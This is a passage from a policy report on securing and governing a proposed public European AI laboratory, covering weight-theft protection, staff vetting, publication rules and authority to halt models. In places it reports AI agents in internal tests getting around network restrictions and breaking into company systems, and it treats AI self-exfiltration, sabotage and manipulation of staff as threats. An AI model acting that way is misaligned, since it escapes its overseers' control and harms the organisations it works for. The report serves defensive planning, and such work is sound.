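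Finally, the laboratory should pay outsiders to try to break in. At SL3, the testers should be an elite team with a substantial budget and access to the system's design and code, and they should also test what a dishonest employee could do. A cheap test by a firm that wants to be hired again is much less useful. The results should go to the board as well as the director, because the director may be tempted to postpone an expensive repair until after the next training run.

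### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights are large and most of what a model legitimately sends out is small. A laboratory can exploit this difference by limiting the speed of every connection that leaves the area where the weights are. The time needed to send out a whole model is

time in seconds = 8 × number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ speed in bits per second.

A byte has eight bits, so a model with one trillion weights at one byte each is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, copying it out would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

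| Outgoing speed | Model of 1 terabyte | Model of 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 80 megabits per second | 28 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |

The limit protects large models much better than small ones, as the last column shows for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. A thief who accepted a less precise copy would also have less data to move.

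RAND's specialists argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost free, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Their usefulness depends largely on how many people use the model. One megabit per second is enough to send plain text to 1,250 people at once at 100 characters a second, which is faster than anyone reads. That would suit a research laboratory with a few hundred staff. A public service with 100,000 simultaneous users would need 80 megabits per second, and at that rate someone could steal a terabyte of weights in little more than a day. Images and video would need far more bandwidth. Anthropic said when it strengthened its security in May 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind, so at least one company with a very large number of users considers them practical.

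The 93 days help only if someone is monitoring for intruders. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually stay undetected for years, so a laboratory that checks its logs twice a year could lose the whole model between two checks. At the higher levels, the limit also has to be built into hardware, because an administrator, or someone who has taken over the administrator's account, can change a software setting.

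Even a perfect limit on outgoing data would not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building or taking a copy kept elsewhere. A description of a new training method might fit on one page, which would pass through in less than a second. A rival could learn a good deal by collecting the model's ordinary answers, and a criminal could misuse the model without copying it. The limit also doesn't restrict incoming data, so it gives no protection against someone who wants to alter the weights.

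### Where the companies stand

AI companies refer to RAND's security levels more often than they say which level they have reached. Google DeepMind has used the levels to recommend how much protection particular dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic said in 2025 that its new measures should stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states determined to attack it, which corresponds roughly to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies as a group at about the same level. This is an outside estimate, and a company below that level would have little reason to correct it.

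Attackers have meanwhile become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, told American lawmakers in June 2026 that AI agents could now carry out complex cyber operations by themselves. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a well-known test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A criminal with $1 million can therefore do more than RAND assumed in 2024, and defences built to the 2024 description of SL3 may no longer stop the attackers they were meant for. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but a public body with a small security team may be slow to fix them.

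Two cases in October 2026 involved leading companies, and neither is known to have exposed any weights. In one, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company found the device at the end of September, a few days after someone put it there. OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had taken weights, source code or customer data. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials said the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

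*OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Nobody has made a motive public. If the prosecutors are right, the case shows that an employee with ordinary access can try to obtain secrets that are not in any file. The company found the device within days, which is mildly encouraging.

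In the other case, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a young security company, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours through software from outside suppliers. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day.

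The two companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic thinks Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. The case suggests that keeping weights separate from office systems is worthwhile, but it does not show how well Anthropic protects its weights, since neither company has described an attempt to reach them.

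*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release. The group could use the model but did not have a copy, so Anthropic could end its access. As with the Meta and Mistral leaks, the weak point was a legitimate outside user.

### Training methods and the SL5 standard

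RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to its 2024 work, proposes five more levels for protecting the methods and know-how behind the models. Methods are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Even if a laboratory's servers are well guarded, an employee can give a method away in a short conversation.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, has been working out what SL5 would require in practice. It has more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force published the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March and updated it in June. The standard has 43 controls in ten families and builds on a catalogue of security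 controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange. The Security Level 5 Task Force (2026) wants companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding they need it, and is aiming for SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. This approach would suit a public laboratory. EFAI cannot afford SL5 with its present budget and has no model that would justify it. But it can choose a site with room for a guarded, separately wired building. That room might cost little now and would be very expensive to add later.

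Besides theft, the standard's *Threat Model* section covers an adversary who tampers with what goes into a model, and it treats an AI system that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. Controls such as narrow interfaces and limits on outgoing data also work against such a system, as long as it cannot change them. A laboratory that lets AI agents administer its servers would therefore need to prevent them from changing these controls.

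Some researchers want governments to do much more. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 framework, proposed a national effort to develop the missing technology. IAPS wants American agencies and companies to begin with a small trial of running models securely, to find out what it costs. A trial seems the better first step because specialists agree so little about SL5.

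Official rules are much less specific than either set of levels. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them adequately. Under a voluntary code of July 2025, signatories should state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, but the code does not prescribe a level. The act exempts models built solely for scientific research, so a public laboratory might have no duty under it to protect an unreleased model. In that case, the laboratory's founders would have to write the duty into its statutes.

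Someone would also need to check compliance with security requirements. RAND studied how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health industries and found that a working regime needs a capable lead institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. A government that owns a laboratory can easily impose requirements on it but is less suited to verifying compliance, because a bad result would embarrass the ministry that funded the laboratory. An inspector from outside that ministry would have less to lose by reporting a failure. But the inspector should not run security, because divided responsibility worked badly after the 1999 reform of the American weapons laboratories.

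### Two tiers under one roof

The Centre for Future Generations proposed a laboratory with two tiers to reconcile openness with security. Most research would take place in the lower tier, at SL1 or SL2, and would be open to companies and universities. The upper tier, at SL3 or SL4, would contain models that had crossed a risk threshold, some work on defensive technology, and a unit that would collect warnings about dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to governments. Governments would have to meet strict security standards to receive the upper tier's results.

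The last condition is a good one, but it is politically the hardest to keep. A member state that had paid a fifth of the costs would resent being told that its ministry's computers were too insecure to receive the results. The founders should agree on the security standard before anyone knows which members will fail it.

CFG expected a multi-billion-euro laboratory to attract attackers in classes OC3 and OC4, but it called for SL3 protection of the weights as the immediate priority, with SL4 measures for personnel. By RAND's definitions, SL3 is not meant to stop OC4 attackers, so the laboratory would be exposed to some of the attackers CFG expected while it remained at that level. SL3 may still be the right place to start, since RAND advises organisations to complete one level before paying for the next.

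The boundary between the tiers is also difficult to apply to a model in training. Researchers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and by then they may have worked on it for weeks in the lower tier. Moving it to the upper tier would not remove the copies already made. A training run that could plausibly cross the threshold should therefore begin in the upper tier, and the laboratory can move the model down if it turns out to be harmless.

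Petropoulos and colleagues later wanted security to grow with the laboratory's capabilities. This is sensible because a spy has little reason to steal a model if anyone can download a better one for free. A new public body will probably be in this position for its first year or two, and can use that time to practise SL3 on models whose theft would not matter much.

### Shared public supercomputers

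Much of EFAI's compute will presumably be on public supercomputers, which exist to let hundreds of researchers from many institutions log in remotely and run their own programs. Their jobs often share storage and networks, and a few administrators can usually see everything. RAND's SL3 calls for dedicated devices for weights and as little outside code near them as possible. A supercomputer in ordinary use is almost the opposite and could hardly go beyond SL2 without major changes.

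In May 2020, intruders used stolen user accounts to break into supercomputers in several countries. European centres including those in Edinburgh, Jülich and Stuttgart had to take machines offline, some for more than a week. At least some of the intruders apparently wanted free computing power to produce cryptocurrency. The centres have had years to improve since then, but the case shows how a careless user at one university can put a machine in another country at risk. One of those centres, Jülich, now hosts JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer.

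A centre could isolate part of its machine for the laboratory, with separate storage and network connections and a short list of vetted administrators. Los Alamos went further when it moved the whole of its Venado supercomputer to a classified network. Reserving a block of chips for the laboratory would let it work faster and also make this separation much easier, because outsiders' jobs would no longer run on the same chips. The laboratory would lose some flexibility, because it could not lend idle chips in the protected part to other researchers and would have to lend from an open part instead.

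Spreading the work over several sites increases the risk of theft if each site holds a copy of the weights. Suppose that each site has an independent 5 per cent chance of a successful theft each year. With one site, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With seven sites, it is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or about 83 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and the sites would not be equally well protected. The weakest site would matter most, because a capable attacker would look for it.

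Moving weights between sites also conflicts with the limit on outgoing data. At 1 megabit per second, the laboratory would need 93 days to send its one-terabyte model from Finland to Italy. It would have to build fast encrypted links between the sites and apply the limit only at the outer edge, which would make the protected area larger and harder to monitor.

The laboratory could avoid most of this by using the shared machines only for small experiments and for models it is certain to publish, and keeping everything else at one dedicated site. This would be politically difficult because each state would prefer to supply compute at home. The founders could let one or two hosts provide the protected compute while the others contributed open capacity or money.

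### Host countries, purchasing and intelligence services

RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government trying to copy the weights in secret, but it warns that weights are considerably harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a record of acting against organisations on its soil. A laboratory with machines in seven countries would depend on the restraint of seven governments. Although they are partners, allies have spied on one another before, and the government in power may change. The founding agreement should bar hosts from inspecting or copying weights without the others' consent. Encrypting the weights while they are in use would help enforce this rule, but a host controls the building, and current chips do not reliably protect against someone with physical access.

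An intrusion may begin in one country and affect files in another, so several police forces and data protection authorities could claim the case. The laboratory needs one security chief with authority at every site, including the power to disconnect a machine during a training run. Requiring seven national contacts to agree first would give an intruder extra hours to act.

Public purchasing rules favour open competition, but SL5 restricts purchases to the laboratory's own products and a few extremely trusted suppliers. Attackers can also learn from a detailed tender what equipment the laboratory will use. EU law allows exceptions where essential security interests are at stake, but each needs a justification that can survive a challenge from a losing bidder. A cautious compromise is to advertise the general requirements and give the security details only to shortlisted companies that have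 passed a check.

The security requirements have to be in the first tender. EuroHPC took 16 months to choose a supplier for its Swedish AI Factory, and a laboratory that later decided it wanted isolated storage might have to repeat much of that process. At SL4, RAND also recommends vetting investors and others with influence. For EFAI, that would include its private partners, one of which makes chips.

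Belfield argues that even private developers may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to reach the upper end of SL4 and SL5. IAPS wants the US National Security Agency to offer threat detection to any site that holds frontier weights. A state laboratory has an advantage over private developers because its requests for such help raise fewer questions about favouring one company. The UK AI Security Institute even had an official from the country's signals intelligence agency as its interim director.

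A multinational laboratory would find it harder to get help from intelligence services, because they guard their sources and share intelligence with only a few partners. A French agency that learned of a planned attack might hesitate to warn an organisation that included representatives of six other governments and several companies. Intelligence services also look for flaws in widely used equipment for their own operations, so they may not report all the ones they know about. The laboratory could rely on civilian cybersecurity agencies for everyday protection and invite intelligence services to test its defences, under written terms that forbid them from keeping access afterwards.

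### If the body publishes its weights

EFAI has committed to open science and may publish the weights of many of its models. RAND points out that guarding individual copies of a model that anyone can download has no value. The EU's code likewise calls for developers to protect a model only until they have published its weights or securely deleted them. EFAI's decisions about what to publish therefore greatly affect how long it must keep a model's weights secret.

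Suppose a publicly funded body finishes training a model with one terabyte of weights and releases them publicly three months later. If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief who starts copying the weights on the first day would finish at about the time of the release. The body only has to protect the weights for those three months, which is much easier than protecting them indefinitely.

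A theft before the release could still do harm, because the laboratory would not have finished its safety tests. The hardest case is a model that fails the tests and is considered too dangerous to publish, because the laboratory would have to protect the weights indefinitely or delete every copy. It cannot know in advance which models will fail, so it has to protect every large training run as if the weights might never be released. An open laboratory will also publish most of its training methods, but it may want to hold back one that would make a dangerous capability much cheaper to build.

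Integrity becomes more important after publication, because ministries, hospitals and companies may all build on the same file, and an attacker who secretly changed the model before its release could affect all of them. The laboratory can publish and sign a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight does, so that users can check their download. This proves that the file is the one the laboratory signed, but it cannot reveal earlier tampering with the training data. To guard against that, the laboratory needs a complete record of the data and code it used, a rule that nobody can change either alone, and a protected copy of both from which investigators could repeat suspicious parts of the training.

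## Secrecy, publication and staff vetting

The technical defences that protect model weights do little to protect training methods, because researchers remember the methods and take them to conferences, into their papers and to their next jobs. A laboratory that wants to keep its methods secret has to limit whom it hires, what it tells its staff and what they publish, and each of these limits makes good research harder.

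### The tools of secrecy

Classification is the strongest legal tool for keeping research secret. An official marks information as secret, and anyone who passes it on without permission can go to prison. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depending on how much a leak would damage national security. Its rules forbid officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. A non-profit laboratory cannot classify information itself. It can sue an employee who breaks a contract or reveals a trade secret, but a lawsuit is little use against a spy who has already left the country.

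A laboratory can also divide its secrets into compartments, so that each team knows only what it needs for its work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and each has a 1 per cent chance of being a leaker. If all of them know a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only a team of 20 knows it, the chance is about 18 per cent. If all 100 know it but better vetting has halved each person's risk, the chance is still about 39 per cent.

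However, compartments sharply limit who can discuss their work with whom. A hundred people can form 4,950 pairs, but if the laboratory divides them into five sealed teams of 20, only 950 of those pairs can discuss their work. Staff then miss answers that someone on another team already knows.

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. Investigators check the applicant's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and officials weigh the results. In the United States only citizens can hold a clearance, though a foreigner with rare skills can get a limited authorisation, which never covers Top Secret material. British vetting depends more on residence. Applicants normally need about five years in the country for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, the higher level. Some employers also reserve posts for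 British citizens.

In pre-publication review, a reviewer reads each manuscript and can ask the researcher to remove details or delay publication. By 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, according to the *Financial Times*.

Publication review often comes too late. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to remove details from finished papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. It reversed its advice three months later, after the researchers had revised the papers. The Dutch government separately made one team apply for an export licence before publishing. A laboratory can avoid much of this late intervention by deciding before a project starts which results it might hold back.

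An unexplained gap in publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A laboratory that delays every paper on a subject by the same few months therefore reveals less than one that holds back only the interesting ones.

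### How long clearances take

Staff of a contractor-run American laboratory would count as contractor employees. For this group, the latest official averages reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs are 97 days for a Top Secret investigation and another 126 days for the decision. Hiring more investigators could therefore shorten only the investigation, which is less than half of the wait.

Other American figures are lower because they count different things. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret a few months earlier, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for recruiters, put the government-wide average at 205 days. Jones also noticed that officials had changed one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without saying so. GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress,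 has also found errors in the official statistics.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of the workers the US government vets can start work after a preliminary check, before vetting is complete. Only about half of the agencies supplied data for this estimate. Within the defence department, transferring someone who already has a clearance takes about two days. Few AI researchers are likely to have a clearance, so an AI laboratory would benefit less from fast transfers than a missile manufacturer would.

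Britain aims to be much faster but has sometimes missed its targets badly. In April 2022 it completed only 7 per cent of Developed Vetting cases on time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025) that the service now consistently met its targets. He repeated this in *Defence* (2026) but declined to give detailed figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), publishes its vetting times.

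| Clearance | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Top Secret | 243 days | Average for contractors' employees, 2026 |
| US Secret | 197 days | Average for contractors' employees, 2026 |
| UK Developed Vetting | 95 days | Target for 85 per cent of cases, as of 2023 |
| UK Security Check | 25 days | Target for 85 per cent of cases, as of 2023 |
| Australia, access to Secret material | 70 days | Last 12 months, as of November 2026 |

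American agencies now monitor cleared staff continuously through automated searches of official records, instead of reinvestigating them every few years. ClearanceJobs notes that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new project, and that employers cannot reliably predict how long it will take to resolve.

### Los Alamos and Klaus Fuchs

General Groves wanted staff throughout the atomic bomb project to know only what their own work required. Oppenheimer thought physicists could not solve a problem if they could see only a small part of it, and at Los Alamos he held a weekly meeting where the scientific staff heard about progress across the laboratory. Groves considered these meetings a serious risk but let them continue. Instead, the army closed off the site, read the scientists' mail, listened to their telephone calls and restricted their travel.

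The laboratory tested a bomb in July 1945, little more than two years after it opened. Open discussion was only one reason for this speed, but a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman suggests that it helped. He supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they improved the methods themselves and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman had also reorganised the work, so the ninefold increase in their rate was not due only to the explanation.

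Strict secrecy can also make work less safe. At the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where information was compartmentalised much more strictly, workers did not know that enriched uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos found them storing it dangerously, and the army had to let Feynman explain the physics to them. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake if the team running a model did not know what another team had discovered about its behaviour.

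Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British scientific mission. He had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941. In June 1945, weeks before the plutonium bomb was first tested, he gave a Soviet courier a description of it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Fuchs confessed in 1950.

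Compartments would have only partly limited the damage, because Groves's rules would still have given Fuchs access to the most valuable secret. He worked on the theory of implosion, the method on which the plutonium bomb depended. A ban on foreigners would have kept Fuchs out, but at least two other spies at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, were born in New York. If the ban had covered recent immigrants, it would also have excluded Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division and had been a US citizen for only a few years.

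Oppenheimer's choice still looks right for 1943, when the United States feared a German bomb and needed its own quickly. It is less clearly right for an AI laboratory, because a rival with enough chips could try a stolen training method the same week. The Soviet Union needed four years to build factories and use what Fuchs had told it.

### CERN's rule against secrets

CERN's founders avoided the problem by ruling out secret work. Under the 1953 Convention, the organisation shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

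This rule made CERN's membership possible. The twelve founders included several NATO countries, neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and communist Yugoslavia. These countries would never have agreed on whom to trust with military secrets, and at CERN they did not need to. CFG notes that people of more than 100 nationalities now work there and recommends similarly mixed teams for a European AI laboratory.

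CERN has excluded some partners for political reasons. It ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. It applied the exclusion by employer rather than nationality, so Russians who worked for institutes outside Russia could stay.

An AI laboratory could copy the publication rule more easily than the ban on military work. Armies can use a better general-purpose model as soon as anyone publishes it, whereas they have little use for a newly discovered particle. The ban would stop the laboratory from taking orders from defence ministries, which might reassure neutral members and some recruits. It could also rule out useful work on protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks, because much of the same knowledge helps attackers.

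### What strict vetting would cost

AI research depends heavily on people who have moved between countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working in the United States, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of those who graduated in China have since become US citizens. Even so, an American laboratory that required a security clearance for every post would rule out a large share of the best candidates.

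The Centre for Future Generations cited a finding that 55 per cent of top AI talent was in the United States and Britain. EFAI's founders want to anchor such talent in Europe, so they will presumably try to bring back Europeans who have spent years in California. A residence rule like Britain's would make it hard to give these people security clearance.

Delays in clearance drive away other candidates. If each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of taking another job in any given month, about 43 in 100 would still be available after an eight-month wait, compared with about 72 after 95 days. A laboratory can avoid most of this loss by giving recruits open work while they wait, as the American weapons laboratories do, if it has enough of this work to interest them.

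Suspicion can also drive away people who have already joined. In a survey that Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 61 per cent of about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent said they had thought about leaving the country, following a federal campaign against Chinese espionage. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true share was probably lower.

Petropoulos and colleagues warn that a European laboratory should not copy EuroHPC's nationality requirements and other hiring restrictions. They cite the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of administrators and specialists, so the case is weak evidence about nationality rules in particular.

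### Whom several states can trust

EU countries already have a system for sharing classified information. Each country vets its own citizens, and the others accept its certificate. This is quick and respects national intelligence services, but it makes the whole group's security depend on its least careful member. Groves took a similar risk when he accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs without making his own checks. British security officers had received reports that Fuchs was a communist.

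The opposite approach would let any one member government reject a candidate. If each of seven governments wrongly objected to 5 per cent of good candidates, independently of the others, the laboratory would lose about 30 per cent of them. If rejection required two objections, it would lose about 4 per cent. But one country's intelligence service might be right about a spy and unable to tell the others how it knows. The founders could let a single government block access to the most sensitive work but not employment in the rest of the laboratory.

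Citizens of other countries are harder to vet. A French or Polish agency cannot get a reliable report from the police in Tehran or Beijing, and it may know little about an applicant's life before the move to Europe. Excluding them all would be simple but would shrink the pool of researchers the body can hire. The alternative is to start them on open work and widen their access as they build up a record.

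EU law also generally prevents member states from refusing workers from other EU countries because of their nationality, except in some public-service posts. EFAI could therefore find it difficult to reserve ordinary research jobs for citizens of its seven founders.

Petropoulos and colleagues would assess companies and institutes by their connections as well as their location. The laboratory they propose could refuse a company from a full member country if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government, and could admit a university from a non-member country to a particular programme under strict rules. This takes more work than checking a list of countries but deals better with the actual risk.

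### Open science and its limits

EFAI is committed to open science, which can cover papers, code, data and model weights, while CFG prefers in-house teams. These positions are compatible because an in-house team can still publish. Keeping research in one building makes secrecy possible, but the laboratory can decide separately whether it needs secrecy.

There is good evidence that openness helps other researchers. The economist Heidi Williams studied genes that the company Celera sequenced first and restricted by contract until the public Human Genome Project sequenced them too. She found that the restrictions, which lasted two years at most, reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 per cent, and that the effect persisted after they ended. A public AI laboratory that held back its methods might slow down the universities and start-ups it was supposed to help.

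Openness also helps with recruitment. Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that employers who let them publish offered roughly 25 per cent less pay. His sample was small, and AI salaries are far higher, but a body that cannot match companies' pay should be reluctant to restrict publication, since the freedom to publish is one of the few benefits it can offer more readily than they do.

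Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes that a laboratory's own staff have missed or would prefer to ignore. Secrecy can hide the fact that a programme is failing. Petropoulos and colleagues want sharing to be the default and say that hiding information without a clear security reason should be a warning sign that could lead to a programme being ended.

The case for restricting publication is strongest where a mistake would be permanent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that models with public weights make breakthrough research possible, but point out that nobody can recall them and that users can get around their safeguards. Publishing methods can also be dangerous. A paper that showed how to train models at a tenth of the cost would help poor universities, but it would also help criminal groups and rivals, especially rivals with more chips.

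But secrecy usually only delays others. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at MIT discovered the same method in 1977 and published it, and it became a foundation of internet security. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, so Britain gained little from being first. In a field as crowded as AI, a laboratory should expect others to find most of its ideas within a year or two. Holding back an idea makes sense if the delay is useful, for example if it lets companies repair a weakness before attackers learn about it.

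The right degree of openness also depends on what others have published. The Centre for Future Generations suggested that if openly available models were among the best, a European laboratory should build on them and concentrate on safety and applications. If such models became dangerous, the laboratory should develop closed ones in its protected tier and continue smaller projects in the open. The Centre warned that publishing even the laboratory's work on other people's open models could help attackers.

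For its own models, Petropoulos and colleagues propose three degrees of access:

- The laboratory publishes the weights of models that pose little risk.
- It licenses the weights of riskier models to companies that meet its security requirements.
- It runs the most dangerous models itself, and customers can only send them requests.

The middle option gives companies more freedom, but every licence creates another copy that someone could steal or leak.

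### An open campus with a closed site

Petropoulos and colleagues compare their laboratory to a building with a lobby that many partners can enter and a vault that only a few can open. Similarly, the American weapons laboratories Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share an open campus next to their restricted sites in California. Companies and foreign researchers can work with laboratory staff on the open campus without a security clearance.

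Another solution is to divide people's time. At the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, which GCHQ runs with the university, mathematicians spend half their time on secret work and half on research they can publish. This lets them maintain an academic reputation, which would matter to an AI researcher who expected to leave after three years. However, they have to keep track of which ideas came from their secret work.

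A public AI laboratory could combine these arrangements as follows.

| Area | Work | Who can enter | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campus | Theory, small models, research on public models | Staff and visitors, after basic checks | When the researchers are ready |
| Controlled projects | Large training runs, unusually cheap training methods | Staff and named partners, after the laboratory's own vetting | After a review with a fixed deadline |
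| Closed site | Tests of dangerous capabilities, companies' unreleased models | A small group with government clearances | Summaries at first, details when the danger has passed |

The deadline in the middle row prevents a cautious reviewer from blocking a paper by doing nothing. If the reviewers have not objected in writing within, say, 30 days, the researchers should be free to publish. The reviewers should include at least one scientist who does not report to the head of security. Any decision to withhold a paper should expire after a year unless the reviewers renew it.

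The closed site should be near the open campus, or staff at the two sites will stop talking even about things they are allowed to discuss. The chips can be elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations recommends putting researchers in a well-connected city and data centres where land and electricity are available, so the closed site could be a guarded floor in the city with an encrypted link to the data centre.

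A laboratory that begins with mostly open work may need more secrecy later. Petropoulos and colleagues propose deciding in advance which AI capabilities would trigger stricter rules, including security clearances for much of the staff. That is better than improvising, but the clearances would come too late if the laboratory applied for them only when the trigger was reached. If they took as long as they do in the United States, the laboratory would wait about eight months, and some of its best people might be ineligible.

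It would be safer to clear a small group from the start. If EFAI's founders had begun vetting its first members on launch day, and each case took the American average of 243 days, the group would be ready on 2 August 2027, a month or more after the laboratory's expected opening.

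## Decisions to train, release or stop a model

After vetted staff find out what a new model can do, somebody has to decide what happens to it. The research director usually knows the most about the model, but also chose the project, hired the team and promised results to the member states, all of which are reasons to continue when a test goes badly.

Companies have the same problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) noted that no leading AI company had yet described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything. Outside evaluators can examine models, give warnings and sometimes publish their findings. Governments can do more. In June 2026 the United States suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for some weeks on national-security grounds, according to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). The founders of a public body can write the power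 to stop a model into its statutes rather than improvise it in a crisis.

### Six decisions

The decisions differ mainly in whether the laboratory can reverse them. It can end a customer's access in a minute but cannot recall published weights. The division of authority below leaves most of the reversible decisions to the director. The time limits are suggestions for a laboratory with a few hundred staff.

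| Decision | Who could decide | Evidence | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a very large training run | Director, with an expert board's approval above a set amount of compute | Results from smaller models, forecast of new abilities, security of the site | 14 days |
| Use a new model inside the laboratory | Expert board for the first use, director afterwards | Tests of the trained model, list of systems it may reach | 5 days |
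| Let outsiders send it requests | Director | Misuse tests, an outside tester's report, plan for monitoring users | 10 days |
| License the weights to a company | Expert board | Tests with the safeguards removed, inspection of the company's security | 30 days |
| Publish the weights | Expert board and member states | Tests with the safeguards removed, repeated by outsiders | 30 days |
| Halt training or use | Any researcher for an hour, senior people for longer | A reasonable suspicion | Minutes |

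The approval points for training come partly from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which sets out a design for a hypothetical US government project. The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They would have to do this before training, after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before each increase in the model's access to systems, data or compute. A board of technical experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority.

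A laboratory also needs a rule for when to test a model in development. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever compute, adjusted for better methods, had doubled, while Anthropic's called for them after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. A laboratory increasing this adjusted compute 100-fold would stop to test six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's.

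Internal use of a model is easy to overlook because the model has not been released. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. They want every agent to have a named owner, a written purpose, only the access that purpose needs, and an end date that applies unless somebody renews it.

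Stopping a model should be the easiest of the six decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run through a duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would explain the reasons within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. That speed is realistic for a government body. In its first year, an American system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959 cut the time a critical warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

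False alarms would waste little compute. Mistakenly stopping about 11,400 chips, the equivalent of EFAI's whole planned supply, for an hour on a hundred occasions would use up about 1 per cent of the year's compute, plus some time for restarting. A saboteur could abuse the rule, but not for long if every extension needs a signature from someone more senior.

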